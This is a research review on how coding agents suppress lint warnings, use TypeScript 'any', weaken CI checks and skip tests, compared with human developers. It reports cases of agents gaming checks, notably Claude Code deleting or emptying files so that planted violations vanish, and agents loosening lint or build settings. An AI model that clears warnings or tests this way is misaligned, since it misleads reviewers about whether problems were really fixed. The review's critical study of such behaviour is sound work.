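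Coding agents often leave a warning in place instead of fixing or suppressing it. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 214 pull requests written with Claude Code that were revised before being merged. In 50 of them (23.4%), the revisions included style corrections. One set of corrections dealt with unused imports, unused exception variables and badly ordered imports that a linter had flagged in the agent's original code. Leaving a warning in place takes up reviewers' time but keeps the problem visible to them.

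An agent can also get rid of a warning by deleting the code that caused it. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 violations of project rules in 25 pull requests and ran Claude Code on each request five times per set-up. When the largest model, Claude Fable 5.1, had to find and fix the violations by itself, it repaired them in 45% of the 125 runs. In another 44 runs (35%), it removed the violation by deleting or emptying a file that the pull request was meant to add, or by otherwise undoing the change. Counting every run in which the violation was gone would have given the model a score of 80%.

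In a second set-up, the agent received a list of violations from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. The checker also warned the agent when it removed a file that the pull request had added. With that warning on, the small, medium and large models removed features in 7, 2 and 0 of 125 runs. With it off, they did so in 19, 29 and 17. Wynter's company sells CodeAssure, so there is reason for caution about how well the checker performed, but the deletions by agents working alone do not depend on the checker.

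The experiment did not count suppressions. Its scoring program checked whether the planted violation was still there, so a run in which the agent merely added a suppression marker would count as "not repaired", as would a run in which it missed the problem. The deletions do show that a capable agent will often remove the feature along with the violation. Suppressing the warning is an easier way to get a clean report, and it leaves the feature working.

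Wynter also included five pull requests with nothing wrong in them. Agents reviewing these without the checker usually edited the code anyway. An agent with that habit might well "fix" a false positive that it should have suppressed, although the experiment included no false warnings to test this.

### Do studies of AI-written code count suppressions?

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), the largest relevant study, covers 302,579 commits from 6,299 GitHub repositories. Each commit carries an explicit sign that one of five AI assistants helped write it. The team ran ESLint, Pylint and Semgrep on the changed files before and after each commit. They counted a warning as introduced if it appeared only after the commit, on a line the commit had changed, and as fixed if it appeared only before.

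The paper does not mention suppression comments. By default, each of these tools applies its own suppression markers, so the method would make two kinds of error. If an agent writes an `except` clause that catches every exception and adds `# pylint: disable=broad-exception-caught` to the line, Pylint reports nothing and the commit looks clean. If the clause was already there and the agent adds only the comment, Pylint reports a warning before the commit and none after it, so the method counts the suppression as a fix.

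Counting suppressed issues as fixed could affect one of the study's main results. Liu and colleagues found that AI-authored commits fixed 439,817 code smells (signs of code that is hard to maintain) and introduced 432,748, for a net reduction of 7,069. If agents had suppressed about 1.6% of the smells counted as fixed, there would be no net reduction. The same problem affects the finding that 22.7% of introduced issues were still present in the latest version of the code, because an issue that someone later suppressed would count as gone.

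Some suppressions, such as `noqa` comments, would not distort the figures. Pylint ignores these comments, which are meant for other linters, so it would still report a problem that a developer had hidden from Flake8. The team left out test and configuration files, where many exemptions are. They made no comparison with human commits, arguing that a reliable human-only sample is hard to build because developers often use AI without leaving a trace.

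No published study appears to count the lint suppressions that coding agents add, with or without a comparison to human developers. This is surprising, because such a study would not be especially difficult. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) compared log statements, the lines of code that record what a program is doing, in pull requests from agents and people. Suppression comments have a fixed syntax, so they are easier to find. The study would also have to count the warnings that each group fixed.

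### The repository with 1,066 suppressions

There are anecdotes but no count. In the most extreme anecdote, *Codified-guidance-is-insufficient*, a page in an online catalogue of defects in AI-written code, reports that a Python project called pollypm contains 1,066 `# noqa: BLE001` comments. The project had turned on BLE001, a rule in the Python linter Ruff against `except` clauses that catch every exception, and then used these comments to silence it. Astral's *blind-except (BLE001)* explains that such a clause can even intercept a user's attempt to stop the program.

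The case is weaker evidence about agents than it first appears. The count comes second-hand from an issue in the project's tracker. A companion page in the catalogue, *swallowed exceptions*, places 278 of the comments in one file but attributes them only to "the developer (or the AI)". The 1,066 comments may not reflect separate decisions, either. Ruff's `--add-noqa` option adds a marker to every line with a violation, so one command could have produced them all, in which case they would work like a baseline.

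Warnings about broad exception handlers are also common. Hu and colleagues found that human developers often suppress them, and Liu and colleagues found that such handlers were the most common problem in the AI-authored commits they studied, with 41,374 cases. Because both people and agents write so many of these handlers, a project that bans them will collect many suppressions unless somebody rewrites the code. The catalogue concludes that projects should rely on linters more than on written guidance, but Pollypm did use a linter, and the suppression markers silenced its warnings.

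### Exemptions in configuration

An agent can exempt far more code by editing a configuration file than by adding comments. Human developers often edit the configuration file. The evidence on whether agents do the same consists of one ambiguous example and some statistics collected for other purposes.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* gives the example of a pull request, written with Claude Code, that failed to build because the project's linter did not work with a newer version of Go. A later revision updated the linter, reduced the set of checks, and let the build continue even if linting failed. The study describes this as a temporary measure until a full fix was ready. It may well have been reasonable, since a linter that crashes can't check the code. But a build that continues after lint failures will also continue when the linter finds real problems, and nothing forces the team to restore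 the old setting.

It is also unclear who made the change. The researchers describe it as manual intervention by a developer, but Claude co-authored 41.1% of the revisions they examined.

*When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) reports how often agents edit the files that control continuous integration. Of 33,580 pull requests by five agents, 2,383 (about 7%) changed such a file. Projects merged 67.8% of these, compared with 71.8% of the others. Automated runs succeeded about equally often in both groups, at 75.6% and 74.9%. For three of the agents (Copilot, Cursor and Devin), the success rate was significantly higher, by 1.9 to 6 percentage points, when they had changed the CI configuration.

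Ghaleb interprets the success rates as a sign that agents handle these files reliably, and suggests that they may take more care with them or make simpler changes. But removing a check, or letting the build continue after it fails, also raises the success rate. The study did not record whether changes made the checks stricter or looser, so the successes may include pipelines that were weakened rather than repaired. It also covered only YAML files. Many Python and JavaScript projects keep their linter settings in other formats, such as `pyproject.toml` or `eslint.config.js`, so an agent could turn off a rule there without the change appearing in the data.

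*AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined the quality of agents' changes to build files and found no code smells before or after the change in 824 of 945 files. That is reassuring about the quality of agents' build scripts, but a build file with no code smells can still run fewer checks than it did before the change.

Researchers could measure how often agents loosen checks by comparing the rules in force before and after each pull request. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) recommends that projects require review by designated owners and disable automatic merging for pull requests that touch sensitive directories such as `.github/workflows`. To cover lint exemptions as well, a project would have to add its linter's configuration files to its sensitive paths.

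### Do existing markers influence agents?

An agent working in a file full of `noqa` comments might treat them as the file's convention and add more. No experiment seems to have tested this directly, but one has tested whether existing markers affect how much work an agent does.

Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, prepared two versions of each of six code repositories. Both versions behaved the same, but one had far fewer SonarQube warnings. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 33 tasks ten times in each version. It succeeded about equally often in both, but in the cleaner code it read 7.1% fewer tokens (the units of text a language model processes) and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

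The two versions also contained different comments and markers, which might have explained the gap. The researchers therefore evened out the comments in four of the pairs, stripped nearly all the markers from both versions, and ran the tasks again. In two of these pairs the amount of commentary had been similar from the start, so the markers were the main thing that changed:

| Repository pair | Markers before | Markers after | Token gap before | Token gap after |
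|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sonarcloud-codedatalake` | 542 | about 7 | −29.0% | −30.6% |
| `genie` | 197 | 1 | +5.2% | +3.0% |

A negative gap means the agent read fewer tokens in the cleaner version. The gaps barely changed, and Trivedi and Schmitt, who work for SonarSource, concluded that suppression markers have a negligible effect on how agents work.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The figures only compare the two versions with each other, so if the markers had slowed the agent equally in both, removing them would have left the gap unchanged. The researchers ran only five trials per task and version after the change, although token use for the same task often varied by a factor of two or more. Their definition of a marker included reminders such as `TODO` and `FIXME`, which exempt nothing. Token use also cannot show whether the agent copied the markers it saw. Researchers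 could test that by running the same tasks with and without markers in the surrounding code and counting the new ones the agent adds.

In the same study, agents worked through SonarQube's warnings to produce cleaner versions of three repositories, and the total number of warnings fell from 7,605 to 1,852. The agents declined to restructure a handful of the largest pieces of code and labelled them "wontfix". Some of the drop could have come from suppressions, because SonarQube does not count suppressed warnings. The published marker counts combine the two versions of each repository, so they do not show whether the agents added any suppressions.

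### Who added the marker?

Anyone counting agents' suppressions would have to establish that an agent wrote them, and the obvious clues can mislead. In autumn 2025, a Cursor user reported in *Latest version adds ignores on save* that version 1.7.17 inserted comments to silence lint errors each time the user saved a TypeScript or JavaScript file with a problem such as an unused variable. The user had not asked for this and considered it a bug. A support reply assumed that the language model was adding the comments, but nobody had established the cause when the thread closed.

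This is a single report about one version, but it describes suppressions that neither the developer nor an agent working on a task had chosen to make. A researcher would have counted the comments as human or agent decisions depending on whether the commit carried the user's name or Cursor's label. Bulk tools cause similar confusion. The small Python program *silence-lint-error* adds ignore comments for a chosen rule to every file it is given, and either a person or an agent can run it.

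The labels are incomplete. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) searched 5,682 repositories behind widely used software packages for commits that declared the use of AI. The share of commits that did so rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. The survey could not measure undeclared use, so an unknown part of the remaining 95% also involved AI. A study that treated all unlabelled commits as human work would count some agents' suppressions as human, which would make any real difference between the two groups look smaller than it is.

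Researchers can identify some agents from the traces they leave in files, commits and pull requests. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) offers a set of rules for doing so, and warns that the agents are numerous and change quickly. Liu and colleagues checked 99 labelled commits by hand and confirmed an AI assistant's involvement in all of them. But a label applies to a whole commit, and a developer may have added a `noqa` comment to the agent's code just before committing it. Researchers could tell who added the comment from logs of the agent's session, which record each edit as the agent makes it, along with the warning that came before.

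## Type-checker exemptions in human and agent code

Researchers have not counted agents' lint suppressions, but they have compared how agents and people use one type-checker exemption. In *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle (2026) counted how often each group declared something as `any` in TypeScript, which turns off most type checking for that value. On average, agents' pull requests added nine times as many of these declarations as people's did. This is weaker evidence than the ratio suggests, partly because a few pull requests probably account for much of the gap.

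### How gradual typing works

In a gradually typed language, programmers can declare the types of some values and leave others undeclared. In TypeScript and in Python with mypy, a tool checks the types before the program runs, but nothing enforces them while it runs. *Type Hints in Python Libraries and Frameworks* (Magalhães, Petrillo and Montandon, 2026) gives the example of a Python function, `concat`, that declares two text arguments and joins them with `+`. A type checker reports an error for the call `concat(1, 2)`, but Python runs it and prints 3.

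To let typed and untyped code work together, these languages have a type that is compatible with almost everything, called `any` in TypeScript and `Any` in Python. The checker allows every operation on such a value and accepts it where the code expects some other type. The drawback, according to Nsofor and Greenman, is that passing the checks no longer guarantees that a program's parts fit together, because whether they fit can depend on the values at runtime.

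A programmer facing a type error has four ways to get past it without changing what the program does:

| Exemption | TypeScript | Python | What happens to the value's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the error on a line | `// @ts-ignore` | `# type: ignore` | Usually nothing |
| Declare the value "any" | `x: any` | `x: Any` | The new type allows everything |
| Cast it | `x as Invoice` | `cast(Invoice, x)` | The checker believes the type the programmer names |
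| Assert that it is not null | `x!` | No direct equivalent | The checker assumes the value is not missing |

None of these adds a check at runtime. If a programmer writes `customer!.name` and there is no customer, the program crashes. The marker is still reasonable when the programmer knows that the customer exists but the compiler can't prove it.

### How "any" spreads

In this TypeScript example, one function returns a price as text and another expects a number:

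```typescript
1  function getPrice(): string { return "12.50"; }
2  function invoice(amount: number): string { return amount.toFixed(2); }
3
4  const price = getPrice();
5  const half = price / 2;
```

The compiler reports an error on line 5, because `price` is text. At runtime JavaScript would convert the text and get 6.25, so a programmer might leave the code alone and silence the error. One way is to put `// @ts-ignore` above line 5. Another is to change line 4 to `const price: any = getPrice();`. Some time later, somebody adds a sixth line:

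```typescript
6  const bill = invoice(price);
```

This call crashes, because `toFixed` works on numbers and `price` is still text. Whether the compiler catches the mistake depends on the earlier choice:

| | `// @ts-ignore` above line 5 | `any` on line 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of `price` | `string` | `any` |
| Error on line 5 | Hidden | Does not arise |
| Mistake on line 6 | Reported | Not reported |
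| Type of `price.length` | `number` | `any` |

The last row shows how `any` spreads. Anything read from `price` is also `any`, so the type checker doesn't check a variable that stores `price.length` either, even though nobody annotated that variable as `any`.

Casting with `getPrice() as unknown as number` on line 4 would instead make the compiler treat the text as a number and accept both later lines. The compiler would still report errors about `price`, but based on a false type. The best solution here is `Number(getPrice())`, which converts the text to a number and needs no exemption.

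Ignore comments sometimes coincide with a loss of type information. When mypy can't find types for an imported library, it treats everything from that library as `Any`, and a `type: ignore` on the import line hides the message about the missing types.

### How often people use "any"

Nsofor and Greenman found 28,478 uses of `Any` in 221 Python projects that use mypy. They read several thousand type annotations by hand and identified eight patterns. Some of these reflect the limits of the type system. For example, 6,831 function signatures use `Any` for the values in a dictionary, often because different keys hold different types of value. Python's `TypedDict` can describe such a dictionary if the keys are known in advance, so a more precise type was probably available for some of them. Other uses are avoidable, such as a function in the project wandb that always raises an error but has the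 return type `Any`, though Python has a type for functions that never return.

In a survey on Python typing reported by Meta (2025), developers also complained about the limits of the type system and the difficulty of adding types to old code that uses Python's dynamic features.

Explicit `Any` is fairly rare in published Python libraries. Asare and Nadi (2026), in *How do third-party Python libraries use type annotations?*, examined 11,021 libraries and found that the median library used it for 2.33% of the parameters of its public functions. The mean was 6.12%, because a few libraries used it heavily. But among libraries that used annotations, the median library annotated only about a fifth of its functions. By default, mypy treats unannotated parameters as `Any`, so much of this code goes unchecked even where `Any` isn't written.

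For TypeScript, Bogner and Merkel (2022), in *To Type or Not to Type?*, counted 79,735 uses of `any` in 305 open-source applications. The average application had about one per 100 lines of code, and the heaviest user had more than one per ten. The researchers then tested whether applications with more `any` per line also scored worse on four measures of quality:

| Measure | Correlation with `any` per line (Spearman's ρ) |
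|---|---|
| Code smells per line | 0.26 |
| Cognitive complexity per line (how hard code is to follow) | 0.19 |
| Average time to resolve a bug | 0.17 |
| Share of commits that fix bugs | −0.04, not significant |

A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly, and 0 that they were unrelated. Even the strongest of these correlations is weak, and they might arise because experienced developers both avoid `any` and write cleaner code for other reasons. Lee and colleagues cite this study as evidence that `any` harms code quality, but Bogner and Merkel themselves concluded that developers need not avoid it at all costs, since applications with less `any` did not have a smaller share of bug fixes.

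Much less is known about `type: ignore` comments. Hu and colleagues' study of suppressions did not cover type checkers. Nsofor and Greenman counted 652 `type: ignore[override]` comments. They could find the parent class for 146 of these, and in 118 of those the subclass's method took different argument types from the parent's, so mypy's complaint was probably correct. For *PyTy*, Chow, Di Grazia and Pradel (2024) collected 125 real fixes for Python type errors and excluded changes that only added an ignore comment. This suited their goal of building a repair tool, but it left out the changes that would show how often developers suppress an error instead of fixing it.

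### The comparison of agents and people

Lee and colleagues took their pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset introduced by Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*. They wanted only pull requests that dealt with types, and selected them in three steps:

1. They began with 33,596 pull requests by five agents and 5,080 by people.
2. A program kept those that changed a TypeScript file and either contained type-related code changes or mentioned types in the title or description. This left 1,083 from agents and 655 from people.
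3. One GPT-4o agent judged whether each remaining pull request was really about types, and another checked its decision. This left 545 from agents and 269 from people.

The team labelled 50 pull requests by hand to test the procedure. The program in step 2 found 85% of the type-related ones, and the GPT-4o agents made no mistakes on the pull requests it passed to them. The paper describes all 33,596 starting pull requests as TypeScript, but that is the size of AIDev's whole curated collection, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). This discrepancy should not affect the final sample, since step 2 required a TypeScript file.

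Agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per pull request, compared with 0.24 times for people. In total, agents made roughly 1,180 additions and people roughly 65. A rank-based test found a clear difference (*p* ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁷), so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance or a few extreme cases alone.

The effect size is small, however. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation *s*, a measure of how much individual values vary:

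*d* = (2.16 − 0.24) / *s* = 0.32, so *s* = 6.0

A count can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 6 around a mean of about 2 implies a lopsided distribution, in which most agent pull requests added few or none and some added a great many. The data show only that the average count of `any` is nine times as high for agents, though the abstract's description of them as "9× more prone" to use it could suggest that an agent's pull request is nine times as likely to contain it.

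The agents also differed from one another. Cursor added 2.46 uses of `any` for each one it removed, and OpenAI Codex added 2.34. Devin added the most in total, partly because it had more pull requests in the sample. GitHub Copilot removed more than it added. Lee and colleagues discuss the balance of additions and removals only for agents, so it is unclear whether people removed more `any` than they added or just added less of it.

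### Which exemptions the study counted

Besides `any`, Lee and colleagues looked at other advanced type features. The average human pull request used 2.66 different features, while the averages for agents ranged from 5.50 for Codex to 6.74 for Claude Code, a large difference (*d* = 1.45). The features include non-null assertions and casts, which TypeScript calls type assertions, and agents used both more often than people did.

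But the same count includes features that make code safer, and agents used more of those too. If agents write more type declarations overall, they will probably produce more of every kind. A fairer measure would be the share of declarations that are `any`, which the study does not report.

The study provides evidence about `any`, casts and non-null assertions, but not about how often agents use suppression comments. Its discussion of ways around the type checker never mentions `@ts-ignore` or `@ts-expect-error`. An agent that avoided `any` by adding `@ts-ignore` everywhere could therefore have looked better than one that used `any` instead of suppression comments.

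No one judged whether each `any` was avoidable, either. Finished code also doesn't show whether the agents added `any` after a type error. Lee and colleagues would need to know this to establish their conclusion that agents put successful compilation ahead of sound types.

### Are agents' pull requests accepted more often?

Lee and colleagues also report that projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and only 25.3% of the human ones. They call this surprising, given the agents' heavier use of `any`, and suggest that projects may be storing up problems for later. However, projects rejected 42.6% of the agents' pull requests and just 2.6% of the human ones. The remainder had no decision:

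| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 45.8% | 25.3% |
| Rejected | 42.6% | 2.6% |
| Undecided | 11.6% | 72.1% |
| Accepted, as a share of those decided | 52% | 91% |

The last row shows accepted pull requests as a share of those either accepted or rejected. For people this is 25.3 / (25.3 + 2.6), or about 91%. On this measure people did far better than agents, the opposite of the paper's claim.

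The 91% acceptance rate for human pull requests could be too high, because maintainers may merge good requests quickly and leave doubtful ones open. The rate would be 25.3% if they eventually rejected every undecided request and 97.4% if they accepted every one. For agents, the range is 45.8% to 57.4%, so we can't tell from these data which group does better. Nearly three quarters of the human pull requests are undecided, which is odd and could mean that the records are incomplete.

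The reported strength of the association also looks wrong. For a comparison of two groups and two outcomes, Cramér's *V* equals √(χ²/*n*), where *n* is the number of pull requests. The paper gives χ² = 27.52 and *V* = 0.32, which fits *n* = 269, the number of human pull requests. With all 814 pull requests, *V* would be 0.18.

By contrast, *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) covers 40,214 pull requests of all kinds from the same dataset and reports that agents' merge rates tend to be lower than people's.

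There is still little sign that reviewers penalise `any`. Of the five agents, Codex and Cursor had the worst balance of `any` additions to removals but the highest acceptance rates, at 60.3% and 50.6%. Copilot removed more than it added and had the lowest acceptance rate, at 33.0%. But five agents are too few to show a pattern, and people use them differently. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* notes that developers run Codex and Cursor directly, while Copilot opens a pull request after a maintainer assigns it an issue. A developer who runs an agent directly may discard bad work before anyone else sees it. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that projects decided on half of all resolved Codex pull requests within an hour, which leaves little time for careful review.

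### Other explanations for the gap

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that agents and people may have been doing different work. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* reports that 18.8% of the Claude Code pull requests in its sample improved tests, compared with 4.5% of the human ones. Test code often contains simplified stand-ins for real objects, and `any` is a common way to make the type checker accept them.

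The type of task could also explain why Copilot differed from the other agents. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports 1,993 bug fixes and 1,661 new features for Copilot, the only one of the five agents with more fixes than features. Codex had 4,338 fixes and 10,019 features. An agent writing a new feature has many types to declare and no old `any` to remove, so it will tend to add more uses of `any` than it removes, however careful it is.

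The size of the change also matters, because Lee and colleagues counted `any` per pull request, whereas Bogner and Merkel counted it per line. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents and people differ only slightly in how many lines they add or change across AIDev as a whole. Size alone is therefore unlikely to produce a ninefold gap, but the type-related pull requests may not follow the general pattern.

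Projects also differ, and pooling them can mislead if agents work mostly in projects where `any` is already common. Some projects ban it with ESLint's `no-explicit-any` rule, while others need it temporarily while they convert old JavaScript. Some also give agents written instructions, and *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found instruction files in one in four popular, active projects. Lee and colleagues did not study the effect of users' type-safety requirements.

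AIDev's pull requests end on 1 August 2025, and developers have since replaced the models behind its agents. There seems to be no similar comparison for newer agents, for Python's `Any` and `type: ignore`, or for Rust, where the closest equivalent to a non-null assertion is `unwrap()`, which stops the program if a value is missing.

### An agent that suppresses only as a last resort

*AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026), a slightly newer system with stricter rules, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents to add type checking to two old JavaScript projects belonging to a company. The agents had to resolve each error by adding or correcting type annotations, which JavaScript allows in comments. If they could not do so without changing the program's behavior, they inserted `@ts-expect-error`. They marked real bugs for human review and gave a neutral explanation where the code was valid but the type checker could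 not accept it.

After every edit, the system converted the code to plain JavaScript, compared it with the original, and alerted the agent to any changes. This prevented the agent from satisfying the type checker by altering the program.

The agents dealt with all 633 type errors in about 20 minutes, a job that had taken an experienced developer a full day. On average over three runs, they used 383 suppressions that Pohle considered necessary and 26 that were avoidable. In some avoidable cases, an agent suppressed an error everywhere it appeared instead of fixing its single source.

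About 94% of the suppressions this agent added were necessary under the rule against changing behaviour, so its rate of about five per 1,000 lines is a misleading measure of recklessness. An agent with permission to fix the bugs would have needed fewer suppressions.

An agent could have removed an error by annotating a value as `any`, and Pohle's evaluation would have counted that error as resolved without a suppression. Pohle plans to measure annotation quality in later work.

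## Skipped tests and code excluded from coverage

When a developer or agent skips a test, nobody learns whether it would have failed, whereas a suppression hides a warning that a tool has already produced. Several studies describe how people use skips and coverage exclusions, while the newer research on agents mostly concerns how they add, change and delete tests.

### What a test run reports

pytest gives each test one of these outcomes:

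| Outcome | What happened | Symbol | Does it fail the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | The test ran and every check held | `.` | No |
| Failed | The test ran and a check did not hold, or the code crashed | `F` | Yes |
| Skipped | The test did not run | `s` | No |
| Expected failure (xfail) | The test ran and failed, as its author had predicted | `x` | No |
| Unexpected pass (xpass) | The test ran and passed despite its xfail marker | `X` | No, unless the project makes xfail markers strict |

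Only a failure changes a test run's exit code, so a run that ends with `3 passed, 97 skipped` exits with zero, just like one that ends with `100 passed`, and CI shows the same green tick for both. This is sensible for most skips, because if a skip counted as a failure, a test that works only on Windows would block every change that CI checks on Linux. But a reviewer has to open the log to find out how many tests ran.

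JUnit, a widely used Java test framework, has a marker called `@Disabled`. According to JUnit's *Disabling Tests*, marking a test method with it stops JUnit from running the method and the set-up and clean-up code around it. Marking a class disables every test in the class. If a developer disables a single method, JUnit still runs the class's own set-up code, so it may start a database that only the disabled test needed.

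Unlike skips, some other ways of stopping a test leave no trace in the results. Chromium's *On disabling tests*, a guide for developers of the open-source browser, mentions that a C++ test can be left out of the compiled program on some platforms. Developers can then discover the test only by reading the source code.

A test can also pass without running all its checks. *RTj* (Martinez, Etien and colleagues, 2019) searched 67 popular Java projects for "rotten green tests", which pass even though at least one of their assertions (the statements that compare a result with what the programmer expects) never executes. It found 427 in 26 projects. In 48 of these tests, an early `return` ended the test before its remaining assertions ran. One such test, in the data-processing system Apache Flink, returned early if a component lacked a certain feature, and the component always lacked it. The developer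 probably meant to skip the test where it didn't apply. A real skip wouldn't have failed the run either, but JUnit would have counted the test as skipped instead of passed.

In one scenario in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a colleague of the agent has added code to pytest's configuration file, `conftest.py`, that removes one test before the run starts, so pytest reports 12 passes and no skips. The project's work log shows 12 passes and one failure before that change. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra opened every file, noticed that the full suite had 13 tests, and called the change "functional test suppression". It then asked the colleague why the test was gone. The colleague answered that the test covered a kind of product nobody sends, and that the parser work it depended on would come in a later version. That might be a good reason to use a skip marker,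 which would have produced `12 passed, 1 skipped` and provided a place to record the reason.

### When a skip is justified

The Chromium guide tells developers to disable a test if it can't run in a particular configuration, if another change has temporarily broken it, if it is flaky, or if it doesn't work yet.

Skips for tests that need a certain platform or a missing dependency are the easiest to justify. The developer can attach a condition to the skip, so that the test still runs wherever it is able to:

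```
@pytest.mark.skipif(sys.platform != "win32", reason="Windows paths")
```

An unconditional skip would be harder to defend here, because it would also stop the test on Windows.

Some developers write tests before the code that should pass them. *Unit testing, model validation, and biological simulation* (Sarma, Jacobs and colleagues, 2015) describes this practice in OpenWorm, a project to simulate a roundworm on a computer. If OpenWorm's developers enabled all their tests from the start, every early contribution would fail CI, since most of the code would not exist yet. They therefore skip these tests or mark them as expected failures, and enable them one by one. They also skip tests that check facts about the worm's anatomy until somebody has collected those facts from the scientific literature. Once enabled, these tests show whether the project can use the collected facts.

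Flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, are a harder case. *Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies of Flaky Tests* (Habchi, Haben and colleagues, 2021) cites reports from Google that 16% of its tests showed some flakiness and that 84% of changes from a pass to a failure involved a flaky test. Developers who see that many false alarms start to ignore failures, including real ones. Some teams respond by quarantining flaky tests, keeping them out of the merge-blocking test run until someone repairs them.

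But quarantine can hide real bugs. Habchi and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners and warned that developers sometimes blame the test when the program itself behaves unpredictably. An agent could easily make the same mistake and skip a test that fails once and passes on the next run, even though the two results don't show whether the test or the program is at fault.

### What becomes of disabled tests

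*How Disabled Tests Manifest in Test Maintainability Challenges?* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2021) traced disabled tests through five years of changes to 15 large Java systems, including Hadoop, Kafka and Flink. The study found 3,111 changes that disabled a test or a whole test class, compared with 2,615 common refactorings of test code, such as renaming a test. *Studying Test Annotation Maintenance in the Wild* (Kim, Tsantalis and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, had already found JUnit's older `@Ignore` marker to be common in test maintenance.

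The figure of 3,111 includes skipped tests, tests that developers had commented out, and tests from which they had deleted the `@Test` annotation. JUnit doesn't report the last two kinds as skipped.

Of the 3,017 disabled tests in the study, developers re-enabled 30% after a median of 39 days and deleted 28% after a median of 92 days. The other 41% were still disabled when the study ended, and most of them had been disabled for several years. In 582 of the 1,011 changes that re-enabled tests, developers did not alter the test, which suggests that the problem was often outside the test.

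The team also read the code, commit messages and bug reports for a sample of disabled tests to find out why developers had disabled them:

| Reason | Tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The test failed and developers were working on the bug | 81 | 25% |
| A new or changed feature was unfinished | 62 | 19% |
| The test was flaky | 42 | 13% |
| Someone had to run the test by hand, usually because of its set-up or cost | 38 | 12% |
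| An external dependency had a bug or lacked a feature | 21 | 6% |
| Developers were retiring a feature or restructuring code | 16 | 5% |
| The test was redundant, or a class had inherited it without needing it | 16 | 5% |
| The test failed for another reason, such as a bug nobody planned to fix | 10 | 3% |
| The test was obsolete, or someone disabled it by mistake | 9 | 3% |
| Unknown | 32 | 10% |

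Most of these reasons were probably sound when developers disabled the tests. But developers re-enabled only 30 of the 62 tests disabled until a feature was ready, 7 of the 42 flaky tests, and 7 of the 32 tests disabled without explanation.

Of the 141 sampled tests that stayed disabled, 68% had a related issue that developers had already fixed. Only 10% had one that was still open, and the other 22% had no record in the issue tracker. A forgotten skip is usually worse than a forgotten lint suppression, because a disabled test stops checking the program immediately, while a useless suppression does no harm until it hides a new warning.

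An agent that skips a failing test with a vague reason and never returns to it is behaving much as these developers did, so human practice is not a demanding standard for agents. A developer may remember the skip, but an agent that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones will lose track of it unless it leaves a note where a later session or a developer will find it.

### How agents change existing tests

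Much of the early research on agents and testing examined whether agents write tests at all. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) reports that the share of agents' pull requests containing tests grew during 2025 and varied between agents, partly because they did different kinds of work. But an agent under pressure to get a build passing has to deal with existing tests, since those are the ones its change can break.

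The best evidence on this comes from *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026), a study of 114,134 pull requests merged into 391 Java repositories between January 2025 and April 2026. Of these, 18,375 carried a trace of a coding agent, such as a branch name or a co-author line, and nearly all of those came from Codex, Copilot or Claude Code. The team treated the other 95,759 as human work, though some probably involved agents that left no trace. Every repository had at least ten pull requests of each kind.

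The team compared agents with people inside each repository. In simplified form, their statistical model is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a*ᵣ + (*β* + *b*ᵣ)·*A* + *γ*·log(*size*)

Here *p* is the probability that a pull request does a given thing, such as deleting a test. *A* is 1 if an agent took part and 0 if not. The term *a*ᵣ represents the habits of repository *r*, and *size* is the number of lines changed. The average difference between agents and people is *β*, and *b*ᵣ is how much repository *r* differs from that average.

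The team reports the odds ratio *e*^*β*. For example, the model predicts that among pull requests of 50 lines, 56.4% of those by agents and 43.8% of those by people change test code. The odds are 56.4 / 43.6 = 1.29 for agents and 43.8 / 56.2 = 0.78 for people. Their ratio is 1.66, which matches the reported 1.65 apart from rounding.

For individual tests, the results were:

| What the pull request does | Odds ratio, agents to people | Difference per 100 pull requests |
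|---|---|---|
| Adds a test | 1.50 to 1.58 | 7 to 10 more |
| Modifies an existing test | 0.70 to 0.76 | 5 to 8 fewer |
| Deletes a test | 0.51 to 0.77 | 1 to 4 fewer |

The ranges cover pull requests that change only tests, tests that call code changed in the same pull request, and tests that accompany unrelated changes.

Milanese and colleagues found that agents were slightly less likely than people to delete tests of code they had just changed. Those tests are the most likely to break, so one would expect agents to delete more of them if they often removed tests that were in their way. In a typical repository, 3.7% of the agents' pull requests deleted such a test, compared with 4.6% of the human ones. The gap was widest in pull requests that changed only tests, at 4.6% for agents and 8.1% for people. People seem to do more of the test cleanup, and the team warns that obsolete tests may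 accumulate where agents do most of the work.

### Why pooled comparisons mislead

Earlier comparisons, including one by some of the same researchers, often pooled pull requests from all projects. When Milanese and colleagues did this with their own data, they found that agents' and humans' pull requests changed test code at almost the same rate (60.1% and 59.4%). Within a typical repository, the figures were 55.0% for agents and 45.8% for humans.

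An invented example with two projects shows how this can happen. Each cell gives the number of pull requests that change tests:

| | Project A | Project B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 of 50 (80%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Agents | 18 of 20 (90%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 58 of 100 (58%) |

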